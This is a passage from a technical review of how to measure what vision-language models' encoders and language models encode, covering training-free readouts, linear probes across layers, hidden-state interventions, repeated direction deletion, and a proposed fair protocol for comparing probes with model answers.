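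Models also differ in how much of the drop happens before the output probe. InstructBLIP's accuracy on birds fell from 94.0% after the projector to 60.7% at the output probe and 13.0% in text. More than half of that loss came between the output probe and the text, where labels and format do matter.

### A readout without training

One way to avoid unequal supervision is to read the encoder without training anything. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this for five of the six tasks in *Hidden in plain sight*, and trained an extra component only for the sixth, judging which of two objects is closer. In three of the five, the model sees a photograph with one marked point and a second with four lettered points, and has to say which letter marks the corresponding point. To read the encoder, the researchers compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four lettered points and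 chose the most similar.

The study used existing models that each connect one of four vision encoders to the language model Vicuna. The table shows the results, in per cent, for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

| Task | Chance | Encoder readout | Model's answers | Answers with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching similar object parts | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
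| Matching parts by function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching art styles | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the different object | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The readout beat the model's answers for every encoder and task. DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five of the six tasks when read directly, but the model built on it was never the best. Ranking encoders by the answers of the models built on them could therefore pick the wrong encoder, although most of the answers here are so close to chance that their ranking means little.

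The comparison still favours the readout in one respect, because the researchers gave it the positions of the points and a formula for comparing them. The model has to find the dots and letters in the picture and work out from the question what to do with them. *DepthLM*, a study of distance estimation, found that referring to a particular pixel was one of two main obstacles for vision-language models. With visual markers and fine-tuning on sparse labels, the models reached accuracy comparable to that of specialised vision models without any change to their architecture.

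According to the paper, the developers of these Vicuna-based models trained only the projector and left Vicuna frozen. If so, the language model never learned to work with images. But Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in InternVL, Phi-3-V and QwenVL, whose developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model.

Fu and colleagues applied the same readouts to later stages of the model and could still solve four of the tasks from the projector and most layers of the language model. For DINOv2, accuracy on two tasks dropped sharply only in the last layer. A probe placed only at that layer, like the output probe for dog breeds, could make it look as if the whole language model had lost the information.

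The researchers then gave the model some supervision too. Learning up to ten extra prompt vectors from 1,000 examples helped little. Next, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples, with the same number of trainable weights each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, so the language model could learn to use at least some of what the encoder provides.

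Part of this improvement may come from a more balanced choice of answer letters. On the task of matching points in two views, 49% of the original model's answers would have to change for each letter to appear as often as it does in the answer key. Tuning the language model lowered this figure to 12%, while tuning the encoder barely changed it (50%). A model that stops overusing one letter can score higher without any improvement in its visual ability, so the result does not prove that the language model was the only bottleneck.

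### Information in the arrangement of patches

The spatial results in *Response Wide Shut?* seem to show that encoders are poor at spatial relations. All eight encoder probes (two for LLaVA-1.5, which came in two sizes, and one for each other model) scored between 47.0 and 50.5%, while LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the low probe scores to the encoder and suggest that relevant training data helped the language model compensate.

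However, a picture reaches the language model only through the encoder. Vicuna scored 25.6% when given the questions without the pictures, so most of the information behind the multimodal model's correct answers must have been in the encoder's output, and the probe missed it.

One likely reason is that the probe never received the question. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat also shows a cat to the right of a dog, so the correct answer depends on which animal the question asks about. If the questions ask about each animal equally often, a probe given only the picture can at best tell whether the animals are side by side or one above the other, then guess between the two remaining answers. That gives 50%, almost exactly what the probes scored.

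The pattern is not general either, since LLaVA-NEXT's answers scored 37.6%, lower than its encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues point out that the share of spatial examples in the fine-tuning data fell from about 35% for LLaVA-1.5 to 26% for LLaVA-NEXT, which seems a small change for such a large drop in performance.

Averaging over patches can hide spatial information even when the question is fixed. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* with scenes from a driving simulator. The images in each set differed in only one respect, such as how many pedestrians were ahead or which of a truck's blinkers was on, and they repeated the sets at distances from 5 to 50 metres. They tested six small models, including Qwen3-VL-2B and two training variants of one model, on scenes from a simulated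 town absent from the probes' training data.

Whole-image probes used the average over all patches, while left-right probes used separate averages for the left and right parts of the picture, joined into one vector. After correction for guessing, the whole-image probes could barely identify which blinker was on from any layer of the encoder. The left-right probes reached about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. In the middle layers of the language model, where the probes also received the hidden state at the final position, even the whole-image probes rose from about 10% to 90%. Using only whole-image probes would have wrongly suggested that the language model had information it had not received from the encoder.

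In this study, the language model often made information easier to read, whereas the output probe for dog breeds suggested that information was lost. For Ovis2.5, the corrected accuracy for counting pedestrians at 10 metres rose from 67.6% to 87.8% within four layers of the language model. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) also found that language models can add to what the encoder provides. When the researchers disrupted the exchange of information between image positions in three CLIP-based models, the language model could largely make up for the poorer visual input.

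Orientation was an exception. At short range, the two-part probe could read a bicycle's heading from the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but their language models did not convert this information into a form the simpler probe could read.

Theodoridis and colleagues call it a perceptual failure when the necessary information is not linearly decodable by the last layer, and a cognitive failure when it is decodable but the model still answers wrongly. The first term can mislead because it also covers the bicycles, where the encoder had captured the necessary information. The second diagnosis depends on a probe trained on 400 labelled images per class at each distance, so it has the same problem of unequal supervision. They did reduce the problem of answer format by listing the possible answers in the prompt and, in a separate evaluation, allowing only those answers.

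### Testing for use by changing the hidden states

These comparisons don't show whether the model uses what the probe decodes. Testing that requires an intervention. Theodoridis and colleagues added a probe's weight vector to the hidden states, or subtracted it from them, while a model described a scene. In their examples, the description changed from a lit left blinker to a right one, and the model no longer mentioned a pedestrian, while most other details stayed the same. The intervention did not work for orientation, which the probes had mostly failed to decode.

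Such examples show that shifting the hidden states in this direction can change the output, but the model may still rely on something else when it processes an ordinary picture. These tests also need a comparison with a random vector of the same size, as the earlier experiments with location vectors showed.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) instead changed what the model could see. It used the model's attention in deep layers to find the relevant part of the image, then highlighted that part by masking. This improved accuracy for models from four families without any training, which suggests that the models had located the evidence but made too little use of it. But hiding distracting parts of an image also makes a question easier, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model had already worked out the answer.

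*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, the study of false alarms on building sites, combined probes with a wider range of interventions. It used 355 pairs of edited photographs, with the same worker pasted near an excavator in one and far from it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B were asked whether the worker was in danger and had to answer HAZARD or SAFE. Both photographs in a pair were always in the same cross-validation fold.

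For Qwen, a probe on the language model distinguished near from far with an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.681 for the model's own preference for HAZARD over SAFE. For InternVL, the figures were 0.913 and 0.633. A general bias towards HAZARD cannot explain these gaps, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold for choosing between the two answers. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples of near and far, while the model was asked about danger.

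The clearest result comes from a control without a probe, in which Qwen answered HAZARD for 84.8% of scenes with the worker near the machine, 76.1% of scenes with the worker far away, and 11.0% of the same scenes with the worker removed. Adding a distant worker raised its hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker close to the machine. Even when the worker stood at least 3.5 excavator sizes away, Qwen answered HAZARD for about two thirds of the scenes. InternVL answered HAZARD every time, with or without a worker.

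The interventions are harder to interpret:

- Switching off the eight attention heads most closely associated with near and far reduced the difference between Qwen's near and far scores by about 11%. Eight matched control heads had almost no effect. But when the researcher swapped the heads' outputs between the two pictures of a pair, the control heads had just as much effect.
- Swapping the whole hidden state at the final position reversed the difference in late layers. This is almost bound to happen, because the model computes its answer from that position and the swap transfers everything that differs between the two pictures.
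- Pushing the hidden state away from HAZARD only when the probe indicated a distant worker let Qwen clear 57.5% of the far scenes while still flagging 77.5% of the near ones. Changing the decision threshold cleared only 35.5% at the same rate of detection.

The last result shows that Qwen's hidden states contain information that would improve its answers, but not that Qwen uses this information, because a probe trained on labelled pairs decided when to intervene. A more direct test would be to delete the direction the probe found for near and far and measure whether Qwen's answers still distinguish them, but the study does not report one.

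The probe may not have decoded distance in general either. On 140 unedited photographs, its AUROC was 0.521, barely above chance. The original editing procedure placed the far worker at the available position farthest from the excavator, which would often be near the edge of the picture. A probe could learn to detect a worker near the edge, and keeping pairs together would not prevent this because the cue is the same in every scene.

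### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Deleting the probe's direction seems a simple way to find out whether a model needs the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why it often fails. Suppose y is +1 if the cup is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and the hidden state contains it twice:

h = (y, y).

If a model stores the label y twice, as (y, y), a probe that reads only the first number is always right. Deleting that probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second number. The deletion will ruin the model's answers if they depend on the first number and leave them unchanged if they depend on the second. Neither result shows what the model does without y, because the second copy remains. Deleting the direction of a probe that weighted both numbers equally would have removed both copies, so the result also depends on which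 of several perfect probes the training happened to produce.

Jiang tested this on models trained for simple sequence tasks, such as tracking whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. After deleting the direction found by the probe, he trained a new probe on what was left. In one case the new probe scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% for the first. This check takes one extra training run and shows whether the deletion removed the information.

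To remove more of the information, Jiang deleted one direction after another until a new probe could do no better than chance or he had deleted 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. Amnesic probing worked this way in its original 2021 form. As a control, he deleted the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had lowered the models' above-chance accuracy by less than 5%. Deleting an average of 66 directions lowered it by 97% in Mamba-2, one of the models, while deleting random directions did not lower it at all. A researcher who had stopped after one direction would have concluded that the model did not need the information.

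Deleting too many directions is also a risk, because removing even random ones can reduce accuracy. For a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing 100 decoded directions eliminated 93% of its accuracy above chance, but removing 100 random directions eliminated 59%. With 32 directions, the losses were 83% and 4%, which is much better evidence that the decoded directions matter.

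Even repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can find. In one run on the odd-or-even task, a new probe performed at chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task, perhaps because the information survived in a nonlinear form. Jiang's models were also much simpler than vision-language models, which can hold the same information at hundreds of image patches. An intervention on a vision-language model has to cover every position from which that information can reach the answer.

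### A fairer comparison

For dog breeds, a fair study could proceed as follows:

1. Use the same test photographs and the same 15 options for the probe and the model. Score the model by the probability it gives to each option, labelled with letters in varying order, so that long names do not matter. For spatial questions, always ask about the same object or give the probe the question too.
2. Match the supervision. Compare the prompted model with a readout that needs no labels, such as CLIP's. Then use the same labelled photographs to train the probe and a small set of weights in the language model, leaving the encoder unchanged. Repeating this with 5, 20 and 100 photographs per breed would show how much each gains from labels.
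3. Probe every layer, at the image patches and at the final position separately, and choose the best layer on photographs outside the test set.
4. Delete the directions that distinguish the breeds, train a new probe to confirm that they are gone, and compare the effect on the answers with that of deleting equally many random directions. Questions about something else in the same photographs, such as the colour of the dog's collar, would show whether the deletion had simply damaged the model.

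The diagram study carried out part of the second step by training the language model on similar diagrams with the encoder unchanged, and accuracy on arrow direction rose by 17 points. If LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31% to nearly 90% after such training, the encoder's output would clearly have been usable, and the original model would have had too little training in connecting it with the breed names. If accuracy stayed low while a probe at the final position scored 90%, the model would be failing to turn that hidden state into a name. If that probe failed too, the next place to look would be the earlier layers, where information passes out of the image patches.
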